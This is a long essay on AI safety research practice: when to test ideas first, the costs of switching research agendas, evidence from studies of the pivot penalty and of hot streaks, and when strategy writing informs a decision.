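An experiment may also be valuable even if its readers learn little from it. Researchers who train models to criticise each other's answers, for instance, may teach readers nothing new about alignment, but build skills and tools that would help them catch dangerous behaviour later. A theorist who finds such papers dull has not shown that the work is useless. But the researchers still need some reason to think these skills will carry over to more capable models.

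### Refine

The company Conjecture created Refine, an incubator for conceptual alignment researchers, because it thought the field had too few approaches. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argued that the available feedback and mentorship centred on a few existing research directions and did little to stimulate new ideas. Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, wanted it to produce researchers with their own, radically different agendas. The first cohort ran from August to October 2022.

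By that standard, Shimi gave the programme zero out of five in his retrospective, *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two of the five participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing a bet, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one felt unready to work directly on alignment.

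Almost every softer measure looked good. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and several alignment researchers said the participants had a deep model of the alignment problem by the end. All five participants would highly recommend the programme. Shimi could easily have called it a success based on these measures, but he could see that something had gone wrong because he had a definite aim to compare the results with.

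He blames a lack of optimisation at each stage. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, which drew people who were rather similar to one another. Every participant was also weak in at least one trait he thought an independent researcher needed, such as the ability to generate ideas or to make mistakes and update. During the programme, participants mostly discussed two of his ideas and received feedback on their own. He now thinks the programme should have begun with explicit exercises, a broad tour of existing work, and an attempt to find as many flaws as possible in models of alignment.

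Finding holes in the ideas early would probably have helped, since people defend an idea less stubbornly before they have spent a month on it. But one cohort of five, with no comparison group, can't show which fault mattered most. Another researcher who knew the programme thought it was clearly too short, and expected few new directions even if everything had gone right.

Refine's target also measured whether an agenda was new, not whether it was good. Shimi came to doubt the target for a related reason. Training people to find new directions leaves them to work out what would solve alignment, and he preferred to tackle that question himself with his team at Conjecture. He called that work far more fundamental and neglected than field-building. He may have been right, but he named no target for it that anyone could later score as plainly as he had scored Refine.

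### What to test first

Most projects have several parts that could fail, and many people begin with the easiest. If a hard part then fails, they may have to throw away the easy work. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Jacob Steinhardt (2018) recommends starting with the part that gives the most information per unit of time, which in practice is the part most likely to fail quickly.

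Suppose a theorist has a new definition of deception and wants to build a tool that detects it in AI models. Searching for counterexamples to the definition takes one week, and the definition survives half the time. Building the detector takes eight weeks and succeeds 90 percent of the time. The project needs both to succeed, and she will drop it if either fails. If she searches for counterexamples first, she spends one week and has a 50 percent chance of spending eight more, so the expected time is 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 weeks. If she builds the detector first, the expected time is 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 8.9 weeks.

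The project has a 45 percent chance of success in either order, but doing A first saves almost four weeks on average, only because failed projects end sooner. To order any number of tasks like these, she can divide each task's chance of failure by its length in weeks and work from the highest result to the lowest. A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.0125. This assumes that she learns of a failure only at the end of a task. If a failure could come to light at any moment, with the same probability each week, she would compare −ln(*p*)/*t*, where *p* is the task's chance of success and *t* is its length in weeks. That gives about 0.69 for A and 0.013 for B, so the order stays the same.

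She may do better with smaller tests. Before starting on the detector, she could write twenty short conversations, sort them by her definition, and see whether the results look right. If half the cases she considers obvious end up on the wrong side, she will have found a problem with her definition in a day instead of the week she had expected.

Steinhardt says he made little progress for over a year before working this way and then finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes contributed. The rule also depends on rough guesses about probabilities, and it makes every failure final, when in practice a failed test often rules out only one version of an idea. Steinhardt recommends asking why an approach failed, to avoid others with the same flaw or find a small change that avoids it. He does not count losing enthusiasm for an idea as ruling it out.

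### What AI agents changed

By 2026, AI agents could do much of the tedious work that makes people put off a first experiment. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One submission was about how language models' personas are structured and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model trained on tables is given a new kind of data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in credits for using the model, and separate credits for running experiments.

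The agents reviewed the literature, debugged their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and needed human help with only one technical fault. Both spent less than half of their $3,000. If agents can shorten task B in the example above from eight weeks to one, doing A first takes an expected 1.5 weeks and doing B first takes 1.9. The order then hardly matters, and the theorist has much less excuse for not testing her idea at all.

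Judging the results did not become easier in the same way. The original researchers graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own early ideas, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Its reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap".

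The agents also handled criticism badly. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts but mixed the fatal ones in with minor ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. A theorist can likewise qualify a claim until it rules nothing out. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers could recognise good research, because both papers were bad and the reviewers might have rejected any paper.

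Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but Kirgis and colleagues plan further runs with newer models, which may do better. For now, a theorist can reasonably have an agent build and run a test, as long as she decides beforehand how strong a negative result must be for her to give up the idea. Otherwise she may abandon a good idea because of a test too weak to count against it.

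## Churn between research agendas

Churn is repeated switching between research agendas before any of them has had time to produce results. Someone who reconsiders her agenda every month but never leaves it isn't churning. A researcher who drops a good idea after one weak test may lose a few weeks. If she drops the whole agenda, she also gives up much of what she has learned about its methods, literature and common mistakes, and has to build up equivalent knowledge in another.

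How long an agenda needs to produce something useful depends on the work. Someone who builds evaluations may need three months, while a theorist may need three years. Changing direction every year could therefore be churn for the theorist but reasonable for the person building evaluations.

Someone new to the field might spend three months each on interpretability, evaluations and policy. She has little expertise to lose by switching, and she finds out which work suits her, which she could hardly do by thinking about it. Although this looks like churn from outside, it is exploration if she then uses what she has learned to choose something and stay with it. If she starts a fourth agenda with no better idea than before of what makes an agenda good, it has probably turned into churn.

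An experienced researcher may also have a good reason to leave an agenda early, such as a new law or a jump in model capabilities that invalidates one of its assumptions. But she can easily mistake her familiarity with the agenda's problems for such a reason. After a year she knows those problems well, while she knows the alternative mainly from talks and papers by people who like it. The alternative will tend to look better even if the two are equally good, and a year after she switches, she will know its problems too.

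### Cotra's account

Ajeya Cotra's essay about her decade of grand plans, and the desperate searches between them, is the fullest first-person account of repeated switching. Her plans included community building, a hiring round, philosophy, forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, business operations, alignment agendas, grantmaking and finally risk assessment at METR. At one point she took four months' leave to work out what she should be doing, and says she failed to. Nothing she built lasted two years, but this doesn't show that she cut everything off early, because some of the projects may have been short by nature. A hiring round, for example, ends once the new staff have accepted.

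She attributes the shame and dissatisfaction to pride, a sense that she should be able to do far more. Her husband tells her that the worry is wasted effort, and she has no great reply. She thinks she might choose and carry out projects better if she stopped interrupting herself with fears that she is on the wrong one. But she also fears that she spends too long choosing, gives things up too soon, and doesn't explore widely enough. Advice to persist or to explore more would therefore add little to what she already tells herself. She also admits that part of her still regards this vigilance as a virtue, despite the arguments she accepts against it.

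Other people valued her work. When she left Open Philanthropy after more than nine years, her manager expected many of the roughly 45 people on the AI team to worry about her leaving, and encouraged her to tell them that she believed in what they were doing. She had also hired many people she thought highly of. The essay doesn't show whether she or her colleagues judged her work more accurately, or what she would have achieved by staying with any one plan.

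She found some relief in working closely with other people. At METR she joined a small team to work on a shared project, and during the most intense period of writing, her main co-author was available day and night. On earlier projects she had struggled alone with daily doubts for weeks or months. Now she and her co-author talked through them and found ways to phrase a difficult point or rescue a partly right argument. "I had never realized working could be so easy," she writes. Working with others seems to have helped her get through the project, which is valuable for someone who tends to leave in the middle, but afterward she went back to asking whether she should be doing something completely different.

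### The restart cost

A researcher who switches agendas loses output while she learns the new one. Suppose she produces one unit of progress a month on her current agenda. She could produce 1.3 units a month on another, but only after four months of learning in which she produces nothing. After *t* months, she will have *t* units if she stays and 1.3 × (*t* − 4) if she switches. These are equal at *t* = 5.2 / 0.3, or about 17 months. Until then, she will have produced less than if she had stayed, even though she was right that the new agenda was better.

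If a new agenda is more productive than the old one by a fraction *g* and takes *c* months to learn, a researcher who switches needs *c*(1 + *g*)/*g* months to match the output they would have had by staying. With four months of learning, that is 8 months for an agenda that is twice as productive and 44 months for one that is only 10 percent better, which is longer than many grants last. Since researchers can rarely tell a 30 percent advantage from a 10 percent one in advance, they should be wary of switching for a modest improvement.

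Now suppose she switches every year, always to an agenda 30 percent better than her original one. She produces 1.3 × 8 = 10.4 units a year, compared with 12 if she had never moved. Over two years, switching once and then staying gives 26 units, more than the 24 she would produce by never switching, but switching again in the second year reduces the total to 20.8.

Yearly switching can work if each agenda is 30 percent better than the one before it. She would then have 23.9 units after two years and would pull ahead in the third. But she would have to keep finding improvements that large, and the third new agenda would have to be more than twice as productive as her original one. If the agendas are all equally good, and each only looks better until she starts work on it, she gets 8 units a year and loses a third of her output. Her own history is some evidence of which case she is in. If the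 last two agendas she moved to turned out no better than the ones she left, she should expect the same of the next.

The four months are only an illustration. Someone who moves from interpretability to evaluations keeps her programming skills and much of her knowledge of language models, and might need only one month. In that case, an agenda that is 30 percent better overtakes the old one after a little over four months. The calculation also assumes that progress is steady. Many agendas produce most of their results late, once the tools work and the researcher knows which questions to ask, so the calculation greatly understates what someone loses by leaving such an agenda after a year.

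### The pivot penalty

Studies of scientists in general give some idea of how well people do after they move. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* that the impact of new work falls steeply the further researchers move from their previous work. They analysed 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015, according to Academica's news summary *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*.

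An earlier version, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024), explains how they measured the distance. For each new paper, they counted how often it cited each journal, and compared these counts with those for the author's papers over the previous three years. The size of the pivot is one minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of counts:

Φ = 1 − (*R*ₙₑw · *R*ₚₐₛₜ) / (‖*R*ₙₑw‖ ‖*R*ₚₐₛₜ‖)

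A paper that cites the same journals as the author's earlier work, in the same proportions, has a pivot of 0, and one that cites only journals new to the author has a pivot of 1. If an author used to cite journals A and B equally, and her new paper cites B and C equally, the pivot is 0.5. For patents, the measure uses technology categories instead of journals.

Hill and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was among the 5 percent most cited in its field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots were hits 7.4 percent of the time, and those with the largest 2.2 percent. Part of that gap could arise because weaker researchers pivot more, so they also compared each researcher's papers with one another. The gap shrank but remained large. The papers with a researcher's smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than her other work, and those with her largest were 1.8 points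 less likely.

Large pivots were even rarer among the top 1 percent and top 0.1 percent of papers than among the top 5 percent, so pivoting does not appear to offer a better chance of a breakthrough in return for a lower chance of ordinary success. Papers that followed large pivots tended to combine ideas in unusual ways, but they lacked a good grounding in the combinations that people in the field already relied on.

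Retractions offer one test of whether pivoting itself causes the decline, because they give researchers who had been building on the retracted paper a reason to move. After a retraction, these researchers made larger pivots than similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points relative to that group. Among those who had cited the retracted paper more than once, it fell by 0.7 points. These declines are noticeable against a baseline of 5 percent. But a retraction can also damage work already built on the paper, so the pivot may not explain the whole decline.

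The COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers to a new subject. The median pivot in 2020 was 0.82 for papers on COVID-19 and 0.60 for other papers. The papers were too recent to judge fairly by citations, so Hill and colleagues used the past hit rate of the journal that published each one. COVID papers did better than others on average. Yet the penalty for large pivots remained steep among them, and the 45 percent with the largest pivots appeared in journals with lower hit rates than non-COVID papers with a median or smaller pivot.

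People disagree about whether the penalty reflects worse work or an unfair reception. *Nature* published the study with an editorial, *Researchers who 'pivot' into new fields should not be given a citation penalty* (2025), which argued, according to Academica's summary, that institutions should encourage and celebrate a willingness to explore new fields. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) called part of the penalty defensible, because a cell biologist who wants to contribute to linguistics must first learn its history and methods. The evidence suggests that worse work accounts for most of the penalty. Among papers by the same researcher in the same journal, which have nearly the same audience, the penalty was only about 28 percent less steep. Investors, who have little reason to care about academic reputations, also placed less value on patents with large pivots.

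The distinction matters in AI safety because a researcher who cares about reducing risk can ignore a penalty that comes from reviewers not knowing her name, but not one that comes from her own inexperience. Citations are also a poor measure of how much her work reduces risk. Moving from a crowded subject to a neglected one could be the most useful thing she ever does, even if she loses most of her readers.

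Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, summarise one evaluator's assessment of the study for The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research. The evaluator praised the data but thought the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The evaluator also thought slower rewards or changing journal preferences might explain some of the results, and questioned the use of journals where fields might have worked. Hill and colleagues had repeated the analysis with fields and with other periods for counting citations, and got similar results, which partly answers these concerns.

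Another problem is that measuring pivots by journals may miss changes of agenda within AI safety. Papers on interpretability and on evaluations cite many of the same conferences, so a move between the two might barely register, while a move from mathematics into policy would look very large. The study also counts every paper that lists a person as an author, so a statistician who helps some doctors with one paper may appear to have made a large pivot without having changed her agenda.

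### Frequent switches and large ones

Several other studies favour moving, and some of the disagreement comes from what they count as a move. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, studied 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers each in the journals of the American Physical Society. They grouped each physicist's papers into topics by their shared references and calculated the chance that two successive papers belonged to different topics. The most productive physicists switched less than average in the first 12 years of their careers and more than average later. The physicists with the most citations per paper switched less at every stage.

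This measure counts both people who work on two topics in parallel and people who abandon one for another, though only working in parallel is compatible with keeping an agenda. It also excludes anyone who changed topics so often that they never published 50 papers, although results were similar for physicists with at least 20.

*Become a better you* (2021) measured the overall change in research direction among more than 14,000 physicists. Those who changed direction more were more likely to surpass the impact of their earlier work, and those who stayed on familiar topics did not publish faster. The overall change was uncorrelated with the probability of switching between topics. A physicist can change direction a lot over a career without switching back and forth, so the finding is compatible with a penalty for frequent switching. Physicists whose early work did poorly may also have had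 more reason to change direction and more room to improve, which would produce some of the correlation even if changing direction had no effect.

A study described in *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) divided biomedical researchers' careers into three-year periods. Their work had more impact when they specialised within a period, and also when they changed subject from one period to the next. This is consistent with committing to a subject for a few years and then moving on, but it doesn't support moving every few months.

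Frequent switching may have benefits that citation counts miss. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the literature, lists a study of 1.4 million scientists in which one standard deviation more switching made papers 39 percent more likely to be disruptive, roughly meaning challenging existing ways of thinking. But studies of published papers leave out switches that produced no paper. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) mentions earlier work in which switching raised the risk of failing to publish, so success after switching may look more common than it is.

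The value of switching agendas also depends on what is happening in the field. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at the machine learning conferences ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012, just before deep learning took over. They scored each year's papers from 0 to 100 for similarity to the researcher's earlier work. From 2013 onwards, a score 10 points higher was associated with a citation rank about two percentile points lower, but also with about 0.3 more papers a year. Before 2013, persistence was not clearly associated with a lower citation rank.

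This is probably the closest of these studies to AI safety, where a new generation of models can make an agenda obsolete. But it concerns one unusually abrupt change, and Bao and colleagues do not claim that their findings hold for scientific careers in general. They also count a researcher as having moved if she applied deep learning to the problem she was already studying. She may have replaced an outdated method while keeping most of what she knew about the problem. Safety researchers can often do the same, and it should take less work than starting over.

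### Hot streaks

A hot streak is a cluster of high-impact works in a person's career. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) studied whether people explore or specialise before a hot streak begins. They traced the careers of 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists, and measured impact by auction prices, audience ratings and citations, respectively.

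The researchers measured exploration by how evenly a person's work was spread over topics or styles. If *p*ᵢ is the share of works on topic *i*, and *n* is the number of works, the score is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *n*. It is 0 when every work is on the same topic and 1 when every work is on a different one. They compared the real careers with versions in which the hot streak started at a random point.

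People tended to spread their work widely before a hot streak and narrow it sharply once the streak began. For scientists, exploration followed by focus was 19 percent more likely than the baseline to coincide with the start of a streak. The chance was below the baseline when people explored without then focusing, or focused without exploring first. The topic they settled on was usually not the most recent, most cited or most popular of those they had tried.

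Liu and colleagues suggest that exploring gives people more chances to find a promising idea and that focusing lets them develop it. People may also focus because they happened to find an excellent topic. Even then, a researcher who left every topic after a year would gain little from finding a good one.

The study detected exploration through finished paintings, films and papers. It is therefore evidence for trying several kinds of work and completing something in each, but doesn't show whether it is useful to spend three months reading and writing plans between projects.

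### Staying too long

Other researchers switch too rarely. In *Terminate deliberation based on resilience, not certainty*, Gregory Lewis says he can think of people who changed jobs too quickly, which did some harm to their colleagues and themselves. But he more often sees people stay too long in mediocre or bad work. They tell him they don't want to make their boss sad or leave colleagues to find a replacement. He thinks that giving fair notice and helping with the handover fully meets those obligations. He calls his evidence anecdotal, and people who come to him for advice may not be typical. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a researcher who wants to leave is usually wrong.

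In *If you don’t believe in your work, consider looking for other options*, David Matolcsi describes spending 15 months on the theory team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose agenda he doubted from the start. The team was trying to develop formal explanations of everything a model does. His plan at first was reasonable: either his colleagues would convince him that the agenda was sound, or he would show them that it wasn't, and a group of able people could move to something better.

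After about six months, the arguments were going in circles. After eight, two visiting friends noticed that he changed the subject whenever they asked about his research, and he now thinks he should have quit then. He stayed for another seven months because he was afraid he would find nothing else, which he calls cowardice. He was a mathematician who had tried and failed to become good at coding, and the few other safety jobs for mathematicians looked even less promising. His colleagues didn't pressure him to stay, and they were kind and took his doubts seriously.

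The fear was unfounded. He had started reading widely about AI safety in the afternoons, and after a few months he knew much more about other kinds of work. When he finally applied for jobs, he received offers from the European AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute, and thought he would probably get one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation. He joined the AI Office and, rather to his surprise, enjoyed enforcing regulation more than any research he had done.

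A former colleague disputed Matolcsi's account of the agenda, saying that his objections concerned details several layers down and that nobody could judge them without going into those details. Matolcsi replied that friends with no background had raised the same basic questions within minutes, and that he had never been able to answer them. He accepts that he may have misunderstood the agenda, but either way he was contributing little, so he didn't need to settle who was right to know that he should leave. He makes an exception for people at ARC who work on narrower questions and can reasonably defer to others about the agenda as a whole.

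The time lost to restarting matters much less in a case like this. If someone produces 0.1 units a month where she is and could produce 1 unit a month elsewhere after four months of learning, her total output overtakes what it would have been about four and a half months after the switch. She can shorten that time by doing some of the learning before she leaves, as Matolcsi did. But people who quit and then receive several good offers are more likely to write about it than people who quit and regret it.

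A reader of his essay cited a field experiment in which people struggling with a decision tossed a coin. Those whose toss favored a change were much more likely to make one, and were happier six months later than those whose toss favored carrying on as before. Another reader objected that almost the whole effect came from quitting jobs and ending relationships, that the other results were mostly noise, and that self-reported happiness may be biased. The result for jobs is the relevant one here, but happier researchers may not do more useful work.

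A researcher deciding whether to leave an agenda can learn something from when her doubts began. If she lost faith in each of her last three agendas after about a year, she has some reason to distrust similar doubts a year into the fourth. If she has had the same specific objection since her first month, and the people best placed to answer it have tried and failed, another year is unlikely to help. Agreeing in advance on a fixed period, with a review at the end, would give her some protection against both leaving too early and staying too long.

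## Strategy writing that leads to no action

A researcher who doubts her agenda, or has just left one, often writes about what to do next. She may draft a vision document describing a project or organisation she would like to exist, or write out her threat model or a theory of change for her own work. Each can be a few pages long and take a weekend.

Some strategy writing is far longer. In *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI strategy at Open Philanthropy, describes reports that give a tentative numerical answer to a very large question, such as when transformative AI will arrive or how hard alignment will be. By his count, Open Philanthropy's reports on AI timelines total about 1,185 pages. He says he learns most from work so thorough that it often takes one to five years of full-time effort.

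### Three jobs

Strategy writing can settle a decision the author faces, inform someone else's decision, or train the author's judgement for later decisions, but a document can easily do none of these.

Suppose a researcher spends six weeks on a paper about how AI companies should respond if one of their models attempts sabotage. She has already committed to her next project, so the paper doesn't inform any decision of her own. She posts it on a forum, but nobody who sets policy at an AI company reads it. Writing it doesn't change her opinion, and no reader raises a serious objection. Forty people upvote it, which makes it harder to notice that the paper had no effect.

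Training is the easiest of these benefits to claim afterwards, because almost any writing teaches the author something. Newcomers sometimes write a threat model purely for practice, and even Cotra's unused vision documents may have taught her a good deal. The claim is more convincing if authors can name something they now do differently.

### The case for strategy research

Rozendal and colleagues classify research by how directly it bears on action. Values research concerns what to care about. If the answer includes reducing existential risk, strategy research concerns how best to do that, for instance how to divide effort between AI and other dangers. If the resulting plan includes reducing competition over human-level AI, tactics research covers how to carry out that part, perhaps by finding ways for the American and Chinese governments to build trust. Informing research provides the facts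 about the world that all of this depends on, and improvement research provides better methods. Much research fits more than one type.

Some advocates of more strategy research argue that people who skip it still act on a strategy, but an implicit, unexamined one. For example, people may assume they should try to persuade influential people of anything that seems important, though doing so can cause harm. A strategy also helps people use new facts. Someone who hears of a better method of gene writing but has no view of how the main risks arise can't tell whether the news should change anything.

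Rozendal and colleagues expected the value of each level of research to follow an S-curve. They thought progress would be slow while the concepts were muddled, speed up as each answer raised clearer questions, and slow again when the remaining questions were too hard or too detailed for that level. They therefore recommended working at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information, which they believed was strategy. The curve is an assumption, though, and the essay also explained why they thought the world needed Convergence, a new organisation for strategy research.

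They add that strategy research is less likely than direct action to cause harm, because its recommendations are general and people have time to correct mistakes before acting on them. But its distance from action also makes it less likely to do good. They accept that information is valuable only if it eventually affects the world, and think it very likely that some strategy projects waste money and talent.

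The critic who doubted that outside researchers could usefully divide resources between risks also thought that many crucial considerations remained undiscovered. But he believed this type of research had already found almost all the ones it could reliably identify. He invited the researchers to prove him wrong by producing valuable results within a few years. Kristoffersson hoped to produce them sooner, but said that foundational research might need time.

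Muehlhauser makes a similar case for AI in particular. He thinks people find it very hard to tell which intermediate goals would reduce the risk and which would increase it. If he is right, a good answer for even one such goal would be very valuable. Each researcher still has to judge whether she is likely to produce one and whether anybody would use it.

### Karnofsky's method

In *Learning By Writing*, Karnofsky (2022) recommends starting to write almost at once, whereas many people first try to read everything on both sides of a question. He picks a claim that might be true and would be important if it were, reads the most prominent one to three pieces on each side, then writes down and defends a conclusion he is not yet qualified to hold. He lists the weaknesses in his case and investigates whichever one seems most likely to change his mind. As soon as his view changes, he stops reading,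 rewrites the claim, and repeats the process.

His example is the claim that human life has steadily got better. After writing down his case, he saw that it was much weaker on hunter-gatherers, so another close look at a chart of the last few hundred years would add little. He then tried defending the opposite view, that hunter-gatherers had important things right and agriculture ruined them. He came to think both views were wrong and moved on to more detailed questions about violence and relations between men and women.

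A safety researcher could do the same with the claim that AI companies will ignore bad evaluation results unless a law stops them. Looking for companies that delayed a release when no law required it would help her more than reading a general history of evaluations. A few such cases might lead her to revise the claim within a day.

When Karnofsky can no longer easily find flaws in a draft, he shows it to people he knows, and later to experts and the public, to see whether they can find more. He warns that this method is not quick or pleasant. He often realises after a long investigation that most of it was unnecessary, and about half the time he ends up agreeing with the experts anyway.

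### Getting stuck, and stopping

In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, Karnofsky describes trying in 2007 to write a page explaining what GiveWell's charity recommendations meant, though he warns that he reconstructed the story from memory long afterwards. He first wrote that GiveWell looked for the single charity that could save the most lives per dollar, but he couldn't defend this because he had no idea how to compare the charities it was considering with cancer research. In his next version, he wrote only that GiveWell had arbitrarily chosen a cause, emailed 107 organisations, heard back from 59, and been most impressed by one of them. He couldn't see why anybody would want to read that.

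He then tried saying that the top charities were those with verifiable, demonstrated impact. To check this, he began going through the websites of the 48 charities that had not taken part. He finished six in the first hour, so he expected the whole list to take eight. After two weeks, much of it spent reading papers about wells and iron supplements, he had covered about a third of the list. He gave himself one more week to finish and reached 60 percent.

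He now thinks he was trying to establish points he only needed to avoid, sometimes by rewording a sentence. He also had no clear idea who would read the page or what they would want, so he couldn't tell which work was necessary. A commenter on *The Wicked Problem Experience* suggested, without really endorsing the idea, that the problem wasn't so hard. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate, had independently recommended the Against Malaria Foundation after a much faster process. A researcher can at least check whether an existing answer is good enough before working out her own.

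In *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, Karnofsky writes that he usually aims to stop working on a piece once it is just rigorous enough to be the best available answer. He judges this by how long a critic would need to show that the conclusion is badly wrong or much less secure than he claimed. He recalls that GiveWell became much more successful once a fairly smart but uninformed critic would have needed at least ten hours to do this. By then, its staff could answer donors' questions for an hour and show that improving any answer would take significant further work.

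Karnofsky also recommends repeatedly estimating when the project will end if the remaining parts take as long as the finished ones. If a writer has spent six weeks on two of twelve subquestions, she will need another thirty weeks at that pace, and should probably cut most of the remaining ones. He treats an early deadline mainly as a date for setting a better one. These tips are for people who are already too thorough, and he says he would give the average person very different advice.

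### A test to apply before writing

Karnofsky suggests showing someone an outline early and asking whether they would find the piece valuable if the author could defend every point. One reader of *Learning By Writing* called Karnofsky's method the research version of being decision-relevant at work. Combined with the requirement that information eventually affect the world, this gives a test to apply before starting. An author should be able to name the decision the document is for, who will make it and by when, and what each possible conclusion would change.

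Suppose a researcher has to choose by 1 March between a job building evaluations and a five-year doctorate, and wants to write about AI timelines first. She would take the job if she thought transformative AI was likely within six years, and the doctorate otherwise. She therefore doesn't need to work out whether it is more likely in 2040 or 2050. If she would actually take the job regardless of timelines, she can skip the document. However good her analysis is, it can't help her choose if she finishes it in April.

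Muehlhauser's report on consciousness, about 485 pages long, seems to do fairly well on this test. Muehlhauser says it helped Open Philanthropy decide to expand its animal welfare grants to help fish. The decision and the people taking it are clear, and they would presumably have decided differently if the evidence had suggested that fish almost certainly feel nothing. However, Muehlhauser is describing the influence of his own report, and he does so in a single sentence. He gives no date and doesn't say whether a much shorter report would have been enough.

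Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, gives the opposite account of his critique of a report by Cotra. The report forecast when transformative AI would arrive by comparing the computation needed to train it with various biological processes. In a discussion years later, Yudkowsky said he believed the critique had had roughly zero effect on Open Philanthropy, which had sponsored the report. He had expected this, so he had put no more effort into persuading the organisation. He could have named a decision (how far Open Philanthropy should rely on such forecasts in its funding) and the people who would make it. But he didn't expect any argument of his to change what they did, so as a way of influencing them, the critique already failed the test when he wrote it. He may still have had good reason to write it for other readers.

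### Slow and indirect influence

One objection is that people often use a document in ways its author could not have named. Cotra's report is an example, because people still disagree about what it did. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, claimed that mistaken beliefs about timelines and risk had controlled funding. A commenter replied that Open Philanthropy had published its reports to advance public debate, and that the beliefs had made little difference to its grants for technical research. The commenter argued that people almost always want to act as if timelines were short, because they have more chance of influencing what happens then. If so, every plausible forecast would have led to much the same grants.

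The report did affect at least one reader. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for forecasting that advanced AI would arrive soon, recalled replacing the estimates in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own and getting a median of about 2030. He thinks working with the model changed his intuitions. Yudkowsky was sceptical, since the output of a model that gives 2030 or 2050 depending on the inputs may only reflect what its user already believed. Cotra may also have used what she learned in later decisions. According to 80,000 Hours, she led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024.

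A paper can therefore have indirect influence, but its author shouldn't rely on it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a policy paper can affect a decision only if four people act on it in turn: someone who drafts a bill, an advocate, a legislator's adviser and the legislator. If each has a one in three chance of acting, the paper has a 1 in 81 chance of affecting the decision. If it could reach a hundred such decisions, its author might expect to affect about one. But many of those decisions depend on the same few readers, and if they ignore the paper, it will probably affect none.

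An author who expects her work to have influence slowly can still name the kind of decision she hopes to inform and the kind of person who makes it, and set a date to check for signs that anyone is using her work. That date is hard to choose. Muehlhauser recalls that he couldn't tell from Saif Khan's first five papers on semiconductor supply chains whether Khan was making real progress on strategy. It took until around the eighth paper, about two years in, for him to see that they made a fairly strong case for a particular set of policies.

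A critic of Muehlhauser's essay argued from Khan's papers that authors should start with short pieces, which other people can criticise before the author commits to a long report. Muehlhauser replied that short papers by different authors rarely add up to much, because each author lacks the background knowledge the others have built up. This objection hardly applies to one author publishing in parts. Someone planning a two-year report can begin with a short paper on one question and show it to a few people who face a decision it bears on. She can then correct any serious mistake they find before she builds on it. She learns much less if they just show no interest, since Khan's early papers might not have impressed them either.

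## Whether researchers think about strategy too much or too little

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI safety researchers deliberate unproductively. The nearest thing to a survey is *Big Picture AI Safety*, which reports 17 interviews with experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked, among other things, which research direction would reduce existential risk the most, what its theory of change was, and whether it could backfire. The interviewer found more opposition to standard views than expected, and a field more divided than outsiders may infer. But people can disagree whether they have thought hard about difficult questions or barely thought about them, and these interview questions were about what the experts believed, not how long they had deliberated.

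The other evidence consists of personal testimony, the impressions of people who advise researchers, and some figures from one training programme. Much of it concerns newcomers, and most people who have written about them believe newcomers think about strategy too little.

### Starting work without a threat model

In 2026, a researcher who had spoken one-to-one with about 75 fellows at five research fellowships (ERA, IAPS, GovAI, LASR and Pivotal) argued that many of them didn't understand why AI was supposed to be dangerous. The researcher thought a large fraction could not explain a single threat model step by step, predict what a leading alignment researcher would say about a new question, or write out their own threat model and notice which parts they had taken on trust.

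This impression comes from career advice, feedback on research and casual conversation, and no one formally tested the fellows. The researcher is less sure about technical researchers and warns that the sample leans towards AI governance. The researcher also admits to fitting the description and perhaps projecting it onto others. A fellow who struggled with a huge question in casual conversation might have done better with an afternoon to think and write.

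The proposed causes are plausible because they follow from how fellowships work. Most fellowships last 8 to 12 weeks, which is barely enough for one project. Fellows usually work on their mentor's agenda, so they can rarely spend three weeks questioning it, though some mentors let them do roughly what they want. Employers can read a paper more easily than they can check whether an applicant now understands alignment better. Fellows at a selective program on AI risk are embarrassed to admit they don't know why AI is a risk, so the most confused are the least likely to say so.

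The researcher recommends three exercises:

- Write an argument for why AI poses an existential risk without looking anything up, and investigate the places where you get stuck.
- Spend about five hours a week reading one senior researcher closely, until you can predict that person's views and explain the reasons for them.
- Aim to be able to explain at least one threat model to a smart outsider by the end of the fellowship.

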